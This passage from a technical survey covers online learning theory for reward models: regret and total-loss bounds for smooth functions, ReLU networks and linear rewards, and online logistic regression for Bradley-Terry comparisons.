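D is exact up to a constant but hard to compute, since it ranges over all trees. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, bound it by a quantity that needs no trees. Let the distance between two functions be the largest value of ℓ(f(x), g(x)) over all inputs, and let N(U, ε) be the number of functions in F needed to come within ε of every function in U. The *entropy potential* is

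Φ(U) = ∫ log₂ N(U, ε) dε,

with ε running from 0 to the largest distance within F. Their theorem is D(F) ≤ 4c · Φ(F).

The proof follows the version space down an arbitrary scaled Littlestone tree:

1. At a node with version space U and gap γ, the two branches lead to version spaces U₀ and U₁. Any function in U₀ is at distance at least γ from any function in U₁, because they differ by γ at the node's input.
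2. If ε < γ/(2c), no single function can be within ε of members of both sets. Otherwise the approximate triangle inequality would put those members at a distance of at most 2cε, which is less than γ. Every cover of U at such a scale therefore splits into separate covers of U₀ and U₁, and N(U, ε) ≥ N(U₀, ε) + N(U₁, ε).
3. At each of these scales, at least one of the two sets needs no more than half as many functions as U, which lowers log₂ N by at least 1. It need not be the same set at every scale. But one of them qualifies on at least half of the range from 0 to γ/(2c), so its potential is at most Φ(U) − γ/(4c).
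4. Always move to that set. The potential starts at Φ(F) and never becomes negative, so the gaps on this path add up to at most 4c · Φ(F).

Every tree has such a path, so the bound holds for D(F). It uses ordinary covers, which don't depend on any input tree, whereas the bounds for arbitrary labels needed sequential covers.

Suppose N(F, ε) ≤ (A/ε)^p and distances are at most 1, as is typical for a model with p bounded parameters. Then Φ(F) ≤ p(log₂ A + 1.44), so the total loss is finite and the bound is proportional to the number of parameters. For the ramps, a grid of at most 6/ε values of θ suffices, so p = 1 and A = 6. With c = 1, the potential is at most 4.03 and D is at most 16.1, about five times the true value of 3.375.

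The bound can be much looser for linear functions. With 20 features, weights of length at most ½ and inputs of length at most 1, (2/δ)^20 functions are enough to approximate every linear function's scores to within δ. Under squared loss δ = √ε, which gives Φ ≤ 20 · (1 + 0.72) = 34.4 and, with c = 2, D ≤ 275. The Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster has a smaller bound for about the first 19 million rounds, even though its bound holds for arbitrary labels.

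A simple rule does far better than either. After each round, it adds (y_t − ŷ_t) x_t / |x_t|² to the weights, the smallest change that makes them fit the latest label. This projects the weights onto a plane that contains the true weight vector, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance to the true weights falls by at least (y_t − ŷ_t)². If the weights start at zero, the squared errors therefore total at most ¼, for any number of features and any horizon. Under absolute loss, the same errors could total ½√T, which is no better than the gradient descent guarantee for arbitrary labels.

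Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that the potential Φ can be infinite even when D is finite. A simple example is the class of functions that equal 1 at a single whole number and 0 elsewhere. Any two of these functions are at distance 1, so no finite set covers the class at scales below 1. Φ is therefore infinite, although D is 1. This means a finite potential is sufficient but not necessary for a finite total loss.

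### Rewards that vary smoothly with their features

The example is again the class of Lipschitz functions from d features to scores in [0, 1], but the score can now change by up to Lδ when no feature changes by more than δ. Each feature lies in [−1, 1], L is at least 1, and the loss is |ŷ − y|^q. The entropy of this class at scale δ grows roughly like (L/δ)^d. A loss of ε corresponds to δ = ε^(1/q), so the integrand of the potential grows like L^d · ε^(−d/q), up to a logarithm. The integral therefore converges only if q > d.

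If some reward function f fits the stream exactly, an explicit learner has finite total loss. Past labels place f(x) between a lower and an upper envelope, the smallest and largest values that the limit L allows, and the learner predicts the midpoint. If it errs by more than ε, the envelopes were more than 2ε apart at x_t and more than ε apart throughout a small cube around x_t, with sides proportional to ε/L. The new label brings them within ε/2 of each other in that cube, so the cubes for different errors don't overlap. Each cube has volume at least (ε/(4L))^d and the whole domain has volume 2^d, so there are at most (8L/ε)^d such errors. Summing the losses by size gives a total of at most (8L)^d · q/(q − d) when q > d.

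The order L^d is unavoidable, because the adversary can place (2L)^d inputs at least 1/L apart and set each label to 0 or 1 without exceeding the permitted slope. When q < d, the adversary can force more loss with a finer grid. With T inputs at least 2T^(−1/d) apart, it can choose freely between the labels 0 and 2L · T^(−1/d). The q-th powers of the gaps then sum to (2L)^q · T^(1−q/d), so the total loss is unbounded as T grows. For a similar class, Geneson and Zhou (2023) had already proved in *Online Learning of Smooth Functions* that the total loss is finite for q > d and grows like T^(1−q/d) for q < d, but they left q = d open.

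At q = d, the midpoint learner's total loss is at most of order L^d · ln T. Doron-Arad and colleagues claim a matching lower bound, which would make the loss grow logarithmically and therefore be infinite, but their proof has a gap. For d = 1 and L = 1, their adversary can assign the scores 1/8 and 7/8 to inputs only ½ apart, which no function in the class can fit. Their claim also conflicts with a result by Philip Long, reported by Geneson and Zhou, that total absolute error for one feature grows like √(ln T). The loss is still infinite for one feature under Long's result, but whether it is infinite at q = d for d ≥ 2 appears to be unsettled.

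Leaving out constants, the growth of total loss with exact labels compares with regret on arbitrary labels as follows:

| Features d | Absolute loss, exact | Absolute loss, arbitrary | Squared loss, exact | Squared loss, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(ln T) | √T | finite | T^(1/3) |
| 2 | √T | √T, up to logarithms | at most ln T | √T, up to logarithms |
| 3 | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | T^(1/3) | T^(2/3) |
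| 5 | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) | T^(3/5) | T^(4/5) |
| 10 | T^(9/10) | T^(9/10) | T^(4/5) | T^(9/10) |

Under absolute loss, exact labels help much only when there is a single feature. Under squared loss they help in every dimension, but with ten features the total loss still grows almost as fast as T. Individual errors must still shrink in the long run, because for every ε, at most (8L/ε)^d rounds can have an error above ε. With ten features, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 80^10, or about 10^19 rounds.

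### Labels that are almost exact

A computed score may occasionally be wrong, for instance when a test program crashes. *Worst-case Error Bounds for Online Learning of Smooth Functions* (Xie, 2025) studies this problem for functions of one feature in [0, 1], when at most η labels are false and the learner does not know which. The loss is always measured against the true function, even when the label is false. If the slope never exceeds 1 and all labels are correct, linear interpolation between known points has a total squared error of at most 1 after the first round. Xie proves that with false labels the total is of order η, regardless of the horizon. More generally, for powers of the error and bounds on the average slope, a total that is finite without false labels remains finite with them.

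This result excludes the first 2η + 1 rounds because the functions may have any overall level. After 2η rounds, half of the labels could fit one level and half another far away, and the learner could not tell which half is false. Confining scores to [0, 1] avoids this problem because no error can exceed 1.

Limiting the number of false labels does not cover small errors in every round. If a rule's scores are rounded to two decimals, each label may be off by 0.005. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to as much as 50 under absolute loss but only 0.25 under squared loss. Doron-Arad and colleagues ask whether a learner's total loss can stay roughly proportional to the best function's loss when that loss is small but not zero, and they leave this open for their general setting. But for a finite class of N functions under squared loss, exponential weights guarantee a total loss of at most the best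 function's loss plus 2 ln N.

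## Do the bounds say anything useful about neural reward models?

Most reward models are neural networks, which compute a score in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a fixed function, the activation. Networks with bounded weights are provably online learnable, but the regret bounds from sequential complexity theory are mostly too large to be useful for networks of realistic size.

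### A norm-based bound

Rakhlin and colleagues limit the size of the weights instead of their number. In their networks, the absolute values of the weights in any sum in layer i add up to at most B_i. The activation is L-Lipschitz, has values in [−1, 1] and maps 0 to 0. Each of the d input coordinates is at most X in absolute value. For k layers they prove

R_T ≤ (16B_1) ⋯ (16B_k) · L^(k−1) · (1 + 4√2 · ln^{3/2}(eT²))^k · X · √(2 ln d / T).

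The factors come from three operations:

- **The first weighted sum.** To match random signs, it is best to put all the weight on the input coordinate that happens to correlate with them most. The best of d coordinates attains a correlation of about X√(2 ln d / T), and the weights multiply this by B_1.
- **The activation.** The contraction inequality adds a factor of 8L · (1 + 4√2 · ln^{3/2}(eT²)).
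- **Each later weighted sum.** As with mixtures of raters, averaging units does not raise the complexity, so the sum adds only a factor of B_i, and another factor of 2 because weights may be negative.

The number of units does not appear in the bound, but the constants are very large. With two layers, 1,000 input coordinates, a million rounds, and L, X and both B_i equal to 1, the square root is 0.0037, the logarithmic factor is 868 before squaring, and the two factors of 16 contribute 256. The bound is then about 716,000, although R_T cannot exceed 1 because the network's output lies between −1 and 1.

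Some of this excess is easy to remove. The first layer needs no contraction, so the three operations above use the inequality only once for two layers, which gives 16 · 868 · 0.0037, or about 52. If contraction cost only the factor L, as it does for independent data, the bound would be useful:

| Cost of the activation | Bound on R_T at a million rounds | Rounds until the bound is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
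| as published | 716,000 | about 10²¹ |
| one sequential contraction | 52 | about 10¹⁰ |
| factor L only, as for independent data | 0.007 | 56 |

All three versions tend to zero like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, so these networks are online learnable. But Rakhlin and colleagues knew of no algorithm for learning neural networks in this model.

The sharper contraction inequality of Block and colleagues applies to the first layer, where fat_α grows more slowly than 1/α² when the number of inputs is fixed. However, its constant depends on the class in an unspecified way and may grow with the number of inputs, so the inequality gives no number for the table.

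Contraction also matters for reward models that combine K scores, for example by taking the lowest of K criteria. The sequential bound of Rakhlin and colleagues adds up the complexities of all K scores. For ordinary Rademacher complexity, *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (2019) proves a bound of about √K times the largest complexity, up to logarithms. With 100 criteria of equal complexity, the factor is 10 instead of 100, but the proof does not cover inputs that depend on earlier signs.

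### Counting parameters instead

For small networks, a bound based on the number of parameters is much better. Consider k units with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with 0:

h(x) = Σ_j a_j · ReLU(⟨w_j, x⟩), cut off at −1 and 1.

Each a_j lies between −1 and 1, and each w_j and the input x have length at most 1. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that changing the parameter vector by r changes h by at most √(2k) · r at any input. This bound and their count of grid points imply that (6k/δ)^(k(d+1)) networks are enough to approximate every network in the class to within δ.

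Exponential weights can use these networks as experts. A network with 10 units and 1,000 inputs has 10,010 parameters. With scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.02, the squared-loss regret for arbitrary labels after a million rounds is at most about 160,000 from exponential weights plus 20,000 from the approximation, or 0.18 per round. This is barely better than the 0.25 per round guaranteed by always predicting 0.5. With 100 million rounds and a finer grid, the bound falls to 0.003 per round.

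Even with the coarser grid, the learner would have to keep a weight for each of 3,000^10,010 networks, so no one could run it. The bound is also useless for a model with 9 billion parameters, because even two units of regret per parameter would average more than 0.25 per round for the first 72 billion rounds.

### ReLU networks with exact labels

The guarantees improve if the labels are exactly realizable. For a single unit with a = 1, Doron-Arad and colleagues give an efficient rule whose total squared loss is at most 1, for any number of inputs and any horizon. It starts with w_1 = 0 and updates

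w_{t+1} = w_t + (y_t − ŷ_t) x_t, where ŷ_t = ReLU(⟨w_t, x_t⟩).

As with the projection rule for linear functions, each update lowers the squared distance to the true weights by at least the squared error, and this squared distance is at most 1 at the start. Suppose the true weighted sum is 0.3 and the current one is −0.2. The ReLU outputs 0, so the prediction is off by 0.3, but the weighted sum is off by 0.5. The squared distance falls by at least 2 · 0.3 · 0.5 − 0.3² = 0.21, which is more than the squared error of 0.09. Ordinary gradient descent would not change the weights here, because the slope of the ReLU is zero at negative sums.

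For k units, their upper bound on the total squared loss is of order k² · ln⁴ d. The proof follows a scaled Littlestone tree and treats large and small gaps between labels separately:

1. A gap is large if it exceeds 1/√d. At a node with a gap of order α, one branch lowers fat_α by at least 1. Such gaps therefore cost about α² each and occur at most fat_α times along a suitable path. Since fat_α is of order k²/α² up to logarithms, each scale contributes about k², and there are only about ½ log₂ d scales.
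2. For smaller gaps, multiply every function by √d. The entropy potential bounds the resulting squared loss by order kd · ln d. Undoing the scaling divides this by d, which leaves only k · ln d.

The factor k² is necessary, and so is some growth with d. The lower bound holds even for two units, which can compute an absolute value because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Let the score be |⟨v, x⟩|, where the entries of v are ±1/√d with unknown signs. The adversary begins with inputs that use two coordinates each. The score is √(2/d) if the two signs agree and 0 if they differ, and both remain possible until the label arrives. If the adversary chooses the label by coin toss, the learner's expected loss is at least 1/(2d) per pair, or ¼ over all d/2 pairs.

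The adversary now knows the relative signs within each pair, but an absolute value hides the overall sign. It can therefore join pairs into groups of four and repeat the game, then groups of eight, and so on. Each doubling of the group size forces another ¼ of loss. With 1,024 inputs there are ten doublings, so the adversary can force a total loss of 2.5 with two units, but never more than 1 with one unit. With k units (k even), each doubling forces a loss of k²/16 until the groups reach size 4d/k².

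Depth makes the worst case much harder. For L layers of weights with k units in each hidden layer, Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that the total loss is of order k^L up to logarithms, with a matching lower bound when d is much larger than k^L. The growth comes from their limit on the weights, which allows a layer of k identical units to amplify its input by √k. For an ordinary deep network, the number of parameters gives a better bound, of order (kd + Lk²) · L · ln(kd). With k = d = 1,000 and L = 10, and constants left out, this is about 1.5 billion, compared with k^L = 10³⁰. But a learner that always predicts 0 loses at most 1 per round, so even the smaller bound improves on that guarantee only after about 1.5 billion rounds.

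All these results rely on a loss that charges little for small errors. Under 0/1 loss, which charges 1 for any prediction that is not exactly right, Doron-Arad and colleagues show that two units and a single input are enough to make learning impossible. If each unit may add a constant to its weighted sum, two units can compute

f(x) = ReLU(θ − x) − ReLU(θ − x − ε),

which is ε up to x = θ − ε and 0 from x = θ onwards. This is a very low step at an unknown position, and the adversary can bisect the position as it did for thresholds. Smaller values of ε allow more bisections, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. However, ten bisections with ε = 2^(−12) cost a learner that always predicts 0 at most 0.0000006 in total squared loss.

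### Can an efficient learner attain these totals?

The bound for k units comes from a dimension and gives no practical algorithm. Doron-Arad and colleagues argue that no practical proper learner exists for two or more units, assuming the *gap exponential time hypothesis* (Gap-ETH). Under this unproved conjecture, any algorithm needs time exponential in the number of variables to distinguish satisfiable logical formulas built from three-variable clauses from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

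Their argument turns an online learner into a training algorithm for a fixed dataset. The algorithm feeds the learner random examples from the dataset and keeps the best network the learner used in any round. If the learner's average loss is at most ε, that network probably has a loss of at most 2ε on the whole dataset. But Goel and colleagues had already shown that, under Gap-ETH, no algorithm can find such networks in time 2^(o(1/ε)) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

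This rules out polynomial-time proper learners whose average loss over d rounds shrinks faster than 1/ln d, including any whose total loss is of order √d or k² ln⁴ d. The formal statement by Doron-Arad and colleagues instead covers averages that shrink more slowly than 1/ln d. That seems to be a mistake, because for such averages 2^(1/ε) grows more slowly than any power of d, so the training result does not rule out a polynomial running time.

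The hardness result does not apply to improper learners, such as an algorithm that trains a network with many more units than the class F allows. Doron-Arad and colleagues leave open whether an efficient improper learner can achieve a total loss that is logarithmic in d.

### Updating only the last layer

Developers can use efficient algorithms with useful guarantees if they freeze all layers except the last. The frozen layers turn each prompt and answer into a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features, so all the bounds for linear functions apply. With features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most ½, online gradient descent has regret of at most 500 after a million rounds under absolute loss, or 0.0005 per round.

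This regret is relative to the best last layer on top of the frozen features. Suppose a fully trained network would have a loss 0.05 lower per round. The total difference exceeds the regret bound after 100 rounds, and after a million rounds it reaches 50,000, a hundred times the bound. On a long stream, the quality of the features therefore matters far more than the update rule for the last layer.

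A compromise is to retrain the features occasionally and restart the last layer each time. If there are n periods of equal length, the regret bounds add up to n · ½√(T/n) = ½√(nT). Splitting a million rounds into 100 periods raises the bound from 500 to 5,000, which is still only 0.005 per round. Regret is then measured against the best last layer for each period's features, so retraining is worthwhile if it lowers the best achievable loss by more than the extra 0.0045 per round.

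### Very wide networks

Theory can also handle updates to all layers if the network is so wide that its weights hardly move. Take a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j φ(⟨w_j, x⟩),

where each a_j is fixed at 1 or −1, inputs have length at most 1, and the first and second derivatives of φ are at most 1 in absolute value. (The hyperbolic tangent is an example.) The learner starts with random weights and stays within distance R of them. Inside this ball, the network differs from its linear approximation at any point by at most 2R²/√m. Adding this error to the analysis of online gradient descent under absolute loss gives

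regret ≤ R√T + 2R²T/√m,

relative to the best network within the ball. For R = 10 and a million rounds, the first term is 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Keeping the second term equally small requires 400 million hidden units. The weight vector of a typical unit then moves by at most 0.0005, so its feature barely changes. In effect, the learner fits a linear function of features that were fixed at random at the start.

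*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb et al., 2023) improves the dependence on T for such networks. It obtains regret of order ln T under both squared and log loss by adding a small random perturbation to the predictions. The analysis also requires a very wide network whose weights stay close to their starting values, so it does not cover reward models that learn substantially new features from feedback.

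### Measuring regret directly

Measuring a network's regret on a recorded stream, instead of relying on the bounds, is difficult. The learner's total loss is easy to compute, but regret compares it with the loss of the best fixed network in hindsight, and finding that network is a hard training problem. Retraining on the whole stream gives a network whose loss is at least as large as the best one's. Subtracting that loss from the learner's therefore gives only a lower bound on the regret, and that bound can be negative.

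The saving in choices that Asghari and colleagues reported depends both on which answers the system shows to raters and on how well the reward model predicts their choices, so it does not measure regret.

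## How well can a Bradley-Terry model be learned from a stream of comparisons?

Because a Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference of two rewards, learning from a stream of comparisons is *online logistic regression* on reward differences. In round t, the learner sees a pair (x_t, x′_t), the same prompt with two answers, and predicts a reward difference z_t, which gives the first answer a winning probability of σ(z_t). The feedback y_t is now 1 if the first answer wins and −1 if the second does, and the log loss becomes

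ln(1 + exp(−y_t z_t)).

With natural logarithms, this loss is measured in nats. A learner that always predicts z_t = 0 gives each outcome probability 1/2 and loses ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per round.

### From rewards to reward differences

The benchmark is now the *difference class* ΔF, which contains the function f(x) − f(x′) for each f in F. Its sequential Rademacher complexity is at most twice that of F. On any tree of pairs and any path of signs,

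max over f of Σ_t ε_t (f(x_t) − f(x′_t)) ≤ max over f of Σ_t ε_t f(x_t) + max over f of Σ_t (−ε_t) f(x′_t).

The first term on the right is at most T · R_T(F) in expectation. The same bound holds for the second term, because the reversed signs −ε_t are also fair coin tosses and x′_t depends only on earlier signs.

For bounded rewards, the general regret bound with L = 1 therefore gives

minimax regret / T ≤ 2R_T(ΔF) ≤ 4R_T(F).

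The difference class can also be much simpler than F. Let F contain all functions with values in [0, 1] that depend on the prompt alone. With unlimited prompts, R_T(F) is ½ for every T. But two responses to the same prompt always have equal rewards, so every difference is zero and R_T(ΔF) = 0. Predicting the comparisons is then trivial because each response has probability ½ of winning, but the comparisons contain no information about the rewards.

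For a linear reward ⟨w, x⟩, let the weights have length at most B and the features length at most 1. Then R_T(F) is at most B/√T, and the regret is at most 4B√T. With B = 5, reward differences reach 10, and the model can express winning probabilities from 0.00005 to 0.99995. The regret bound is then 0.2 nats per comparison at T = 10,000 and 0.02 at a million. If raters are so noisy that the best function has an average loss of 0.5 nats, the guaranteed average loss is at most 0.7 nats after 10,000 comparisons, which is no better than always predicting a probability of 1/2, and at most 0.52 after a million.

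Online gradient descent halves these figures. After each comparison, it adds η(1 − p)(x_win − x_lose) to the weights, where p is the probability the model assigned to the winner. The gradients have length at most 2, so the regret is at most 2B√T.

### Curvature and the exponential factor

Under squared loss, curvature reduced the regret of linear functions from √T to d ln T for d features. Logistic loss is curved too, but hardly at all where the model is confidently wrong. Let m be the predicted reward difference in favour of the actual winner. The loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) has slope −σ(−m) and second derivative σ(m)σ(−m), so

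second derivative / slope² = σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m.

This ratio is 20 at m = 3, 1 at m = 0, 0.05 at m = −3 and 0.00005 at m = −10. When the ratio is smaller, curvature can offset less of the adversary's gains from the slope.

Online Newton Step (2007) approximates each past loss by a parabola and always assumes the worst-case ratio of curvature to squared gradient. For d features, T comparisons and reward differences up to 2B, its regret bound is of order d · e^(2B) · ln T. With 20 features, B = 5 and a million comparisons, this is about 6 million nats, ignoring constants, while a learner that always gives each outcome probability 1/2 has regret of at most 693,000 nats. For the same d and B, the bound for Online Newton Step falls below that of gradient descent only after about 1.5 trillion comparisons.

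Hazan, Koren and Levy proved in 2014 that proper learners, which must fix their weight vector before seeing the next pair, cannot avoid the exponential factor. *Logistic Regression Regret* (Shamir, 2020) summarises their result as showing that the regret of such learners is at least of order B^(2/3) · T^(1/3) with one feature and √(BT) with two or more. The lower bound applies while T is at most of order e^B. On longer streams a proper learner can reach a logarithmic rate, but only with a constant exponential in B.

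### Mixability

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, avoid the exponential factor with an improper learner. They use a property called *mixability*. A loss is η-mixable if, for every distribution over predictions z, some single prediction z* satisfies

average of exp(−η ℓ(z, y)) ≤ exp(−η ℓ(z*, y)) for every outcome y.

For log loss with η = 1, exp(−ℓ) is the probability that a prediction assigns to the outcome. Averaging the probabilities therefore produces a suitable z*, with equality for both outcomes, regardless of the size of the rewards.

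Foster and colleagues' learner is a Bayesian mixture, equivalent to exponential weights with log loss. It starts with a uniform distribution over all weight vectors of length at most B and predicts the average of their winning probabilities, weighted by the current distribution. After each comparison, it multiplies each vector's share by the probability that vector assigned to the winner.

The product of the learner's probabilities over the whole stream equals the average of the products that each weight vector w would have given alone. With N candidate functions instead of a continuum, this average is at least 1/N times the best candidate's product, so the regret is at most ln N. For 1,000 candidates, that bound is 6.9 nats in total, however long the stream.

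For the continuum, let w* be the best weight vector and shrink the ball of all weight vectors towards w* by a factor ε. The small ball has a share ε^d of the original volume. Its members lie within 2Bε of w*, so their loss exceeds that of w* by at most 4Bε per round. The regret is therefore at most d ln(1/ε) + 4BεT, and with ε = d/(4BT) this becomes

regret ≤ d ln(4BT/d) + d.

With 20 features, B = 5 and a million comparisons, the bound is about 300 nats, compared with 10,000 for gradient descent. (Foster and colleagues state the looser bound 5d ln(2BT/d + e), which also extends to more than two outcomes.)

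The lower bound of Hazan, Koren and Levy does not apply to the mixture because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Suppose there is one feature, and the weights 0 and 5 are equally likely. The average winning probability is 0.75 for a feature difference of 2 and 0.747 for a difference of 1. A single weight would have to be 0.55 to give the first probability and 1.08 to give the second.

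Some dependence on B is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues prove that once B exceeds order √d · ln T, every learner has regret of at least order d ln(B/(√d ln T)). With weights this long, the logistic curve is almost a threshold, and the adversary can force mistakes by bisecting the range where the threshold could lie. Each mistake adds at least ln 2 to the learner's loss, while the best weight vector loses at most 1 nat on the whole stream.

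The mixture's weakness is its running time. Each round requires computing an average over a d-dimensional ball, and the known method for approximating these averages takes total time of order B⁶T¹²(BT + d)¹². Even for B = 5 and T = 10,000, this is about 10^108 steps.

### An efficient improper learner

Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), in *Efficient Improper Learning for Online Logistic Regression*, obtain a logarithmic rate at a practical cost. Their algorithm, AIOLI, resembles the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster for squared loss, which also uses the new input before it predicts. Write u_t = x_t − x′_t for the difference of the features. Each round has four steps:

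1. When the pair arrives, add two imaginary comparisons of the same pair, one won by each answer.
2. Find the weights w_t that minimize the approximate losses of all past comparisons, plus the exact losses of the two imaginary ones, plus |w|²/B².
3. Predict the reward difference ⟨w_t, u_t⟩.
4. When the winner is known, discard the imaginary comparisons and replace the loss of the real one by a parabola. The parabola has the same value and slope at w_t, and its ratio of second derivative to squared slope is e^m/(1 + 2B), where m is again the predicted difference in favour of the winner.

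With B = 5, the ratio in the last step is 0.09 for an undecided prediction and 1.8 for a correct one with m = 3. Online Newton Step would use about 0.00005 in both cases. The parabola never exceeds the true loss of any permitted weight vector, so the regret on the parabolas is at least the true regret.

A confident mistake still gives a nearly flat parabola. Here the imaginary comparisons help, because they pull predictions towards zero. In the regret analysis, their effect is to replace one factor of the actual gradient by the gradient that the opposite outcome would have caused. After a confident mistake that gradient is tiny, and its small size exactly cancels the exponential factor from the flat parabola. The result is

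regret ≤ d(1 + 2B) ln(1 + B²T/(2d(1 + 2B))) + 1.

With 20 features and B = 5, AIOLI's regret bound is about 2,400 nats after a million comparisons, and it falls below that of gradient descent after about 26,000 comparisons. The algorithm stores a d × d matrix. Each round takes order d² operations to update the matrix and order B² ln T to solve an optimization problem in two variables. In simulations by Jézéquel and colleagues on the hard distribution from the 2014 lower bound, AIOLI's regret grew logarithmically, whereas that of a standard regularized learner did not. It remains open whether an algorithm that needs so little computation can match the mixture's d ln(BT) bound.

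### How regret depends on the number of features

Shamir shows that the leading term of the optimal regret is (d/2) ln T, half of what the shrinking-ball argument gives. The upper bound extends earlier work by Kakade and Ng on a mixture that starts from a normal distribution over the weights. With variance B²/d for each weight, it gives

regret ≤ (d/2) · (1 + ln(1 + B²T/d²)).

The saving comes from comparing w* with a distribution of weight vectors centred on it. Errors in opposite directions cancel to first order, so a distribution of width δ adds only order δ² to the loss. The width can therefore be of order 1/√T instead of 1/T.

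Shamir proves the lower bound by constructing a grid of weight vectors that can be distinguished from one another using the outcomes of T comparisons. The regret is at least the logarithm of the number of grid points. With one feature, T outcomes determine a weight to within about 1/√T, so the grid has about √T points and the regret is at least about ½ ln T. With d features, the lower bound matches (d/2) ln T to leading order as long as d is much smaller than T^(1/3).

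A logarithmic rate is impossible if there are as many features as comparisons. If each pair differs in a feature that no other pair uses, with u_t of length 2, and a coin toss decides the winner, every learner has an expected loss of at least ln 2 per round. In hindsight, weights of size B/√T with the right signs give each winner a reward advantage of 2B/√T, so the expected regret is at least B√T − B²/2, about half the upper bound for gradient descent.

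For B = 5 and a million comparisons, the regret bounds in nats are:

| Learner | Order of regret | 20 features | 4,000 features | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | B√T | 10,000 | 10,000 | d |
| Online Newton Step, without constants | d · e^(2B) · ln T | 6 million | 1.2 billion | d³ |
| AIOLI | dB ln(BT) | 2,400 | 250,000 | d² + B² ln T |
| Mixture, uniform start | d ln(BT) | 300 | 38,000 | average over all weights |
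| Mixture, normal start | (d/2) ln(B²T/d²) | 120 | 3,900 | average over all weights |

### Reward functions that are not linear

Foster and colleagues also combine mixability with chaining. In the simplest case, they cover the class of reward differences with N balls of radius γ. Each ball has a separate learner with low regret against the functions in that ball, and a mixture combines the N learners. The total regret is ln N for the mixture plus the regret of learning a class of radius γ. With sequential covers in place of balls, the bound has the same form as the one for squared loss and does not explicitly include the range of the rewards.

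The entropy of the difference class at scale 2β is at most twice the entropy of F at scale β, because we can cover F separately on the first and second answers and subtract the predictions. So if the entropy of F grows like β^(−p) with p < 2, the regret is of order T^(p/(p+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For a reward that varies smoothly with one feature, this is T^(1/3), as under squared loss.

### Log loss without a reward difference

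Some preference models output a winning probability directly, and it can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The bound 2L · R_T(F) then fails because the slope of −ln p is −1/p, which is unbounded as p approaches 0. For example, the predictions 0.001 and 0.0001 are very close, but their losses differ by 2.3 nats if the unlikely answer wins. Earlier work restricted predictions to the interval from δ to 1 − δ. This limits the size of the slope to 1/δ but adds regret of order δT, and even the best choice of δ gives poor rates for rich classes.

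*Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (Bilodeau, Foster and Roy, 2020) avoids the restriction by using the *self-concordance* of −ln p, which means that the absolute value of its third derivative is at most twice its second derivative raised to the power 3/2. The second derivative is 1/p², the square of the slope, so the curvature grows with the slope and offsets it at every p. For classes with sequential entropy of order γ^(−q) at scale γ, the paper's regret bound over T rounds is of order T^(q/(q+1)).

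They prove that no learner can improve this rate for winning probabilities that are Lipschitz functions of p features. With one feature the regret is √T, compared with T^(1/3) for Lipschitz rewards in the Bradley-Terry model. The rates differ because the same error in a predicted probability adds more loss when the true probability is near 0 or 1. Predicting 0.01 for an answer that never wins adds 0.01 nats of expected loss, while predicting 0.51 when the true probability is 0.5 adds 0.0002 nats. Bounded rewards keep the Bradley-Terry probabilities away from 0 and 1.

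Bilodeau and colleagues obtain regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for neural networks with bounded weights and Lipschitz activations whose output is itself the probability. If the same networks compute bounded rewards, and the logistic function turns the difference between two rewards into a probability, the general bound gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### An exact formula for the minimax regret

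Sequential entropy alone does not determine the regret rate under log loss. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (Liu, Attias and Roy, 2024) compares the classes (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2 and |⟨w, x⟩|, where w and x have length at most 1 and any number of coordinates. The two classes have sequential entropies of the same order, but regret grows as √T for the first and T^(2/3) for the second, up to logarithmic factors. Functions in the second class are zero at every input perpendicular to w, so an adversary can easily find inputs with small probabilities.

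Liu, Attias and Roy replace entropy with the *contextual Shtarkov sum*. For an input tree x whose branches are the possible outcomes, it is

S(x) = sum over all outcome sequences y of the largest probability that any f in F gives to y.

The minimax regret is provably exactly the largest value of ln S(x) over all trees. If F has only one function, its probabilities add up to 1, so S = 1 and the regret is 0. If F has two constant functions, one giving the first answer a 0.9 probability of winning and the other 0.1, then S = 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for one round, and the regret is ln 1.8, or about 0.59. For three rounds S is about 1.94, and for long streams it approaches 2, so the regret approaches ln 2.

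The formula also yields the optimal learner, which assigns each outcome a probability proportional to the largest Shtarkov sum that could follow. Computing these probabilities is generally impractical because the sum has 2^T terms.

As an application, Liu and colleagues give a short proof of an entropy bound:

1. Take a sequential cover of N trees that approximate every f to within α in every round.
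2. Replace each prediction v by (v + α)/(1 + 2α). For either outcome, the probability under f is then at most 1 + 2α times that under the matching tree.
3. The largest probability of any outcome sequence under F is therefore at most (1 + 2α)^T times the sum of its probabilities under the N trees. Each tree's probabilities add up to 1 over all sequences, so S(x) ≤ (1 + 2α)^T · N.

Taking logarithms shows that the regret is at most T ln(1 + 2α) + ln N. For the linear Bradley-Terry model with 20 features, B = 5 and a million comparisons, this bound is about 280 nats, compared with about 880 for the bound of Bilodeau and colleagues.

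*On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin, 2025) instead uses covers that approximate the square roots of the probabilities. The squared distance between the roots of 0 and 0.01 is 0.01, but between those of 0.5 and 0.51 it is only 0.00005. This reflects the fact that errors near 0 increase the loss more. If the entropy of these covers grows like α^(−p) at scale α, with p ≤ 2, the regret is of order T^(p/(p+2)). A lower bound based on the gapped dimension matches this rate up to logarithms.

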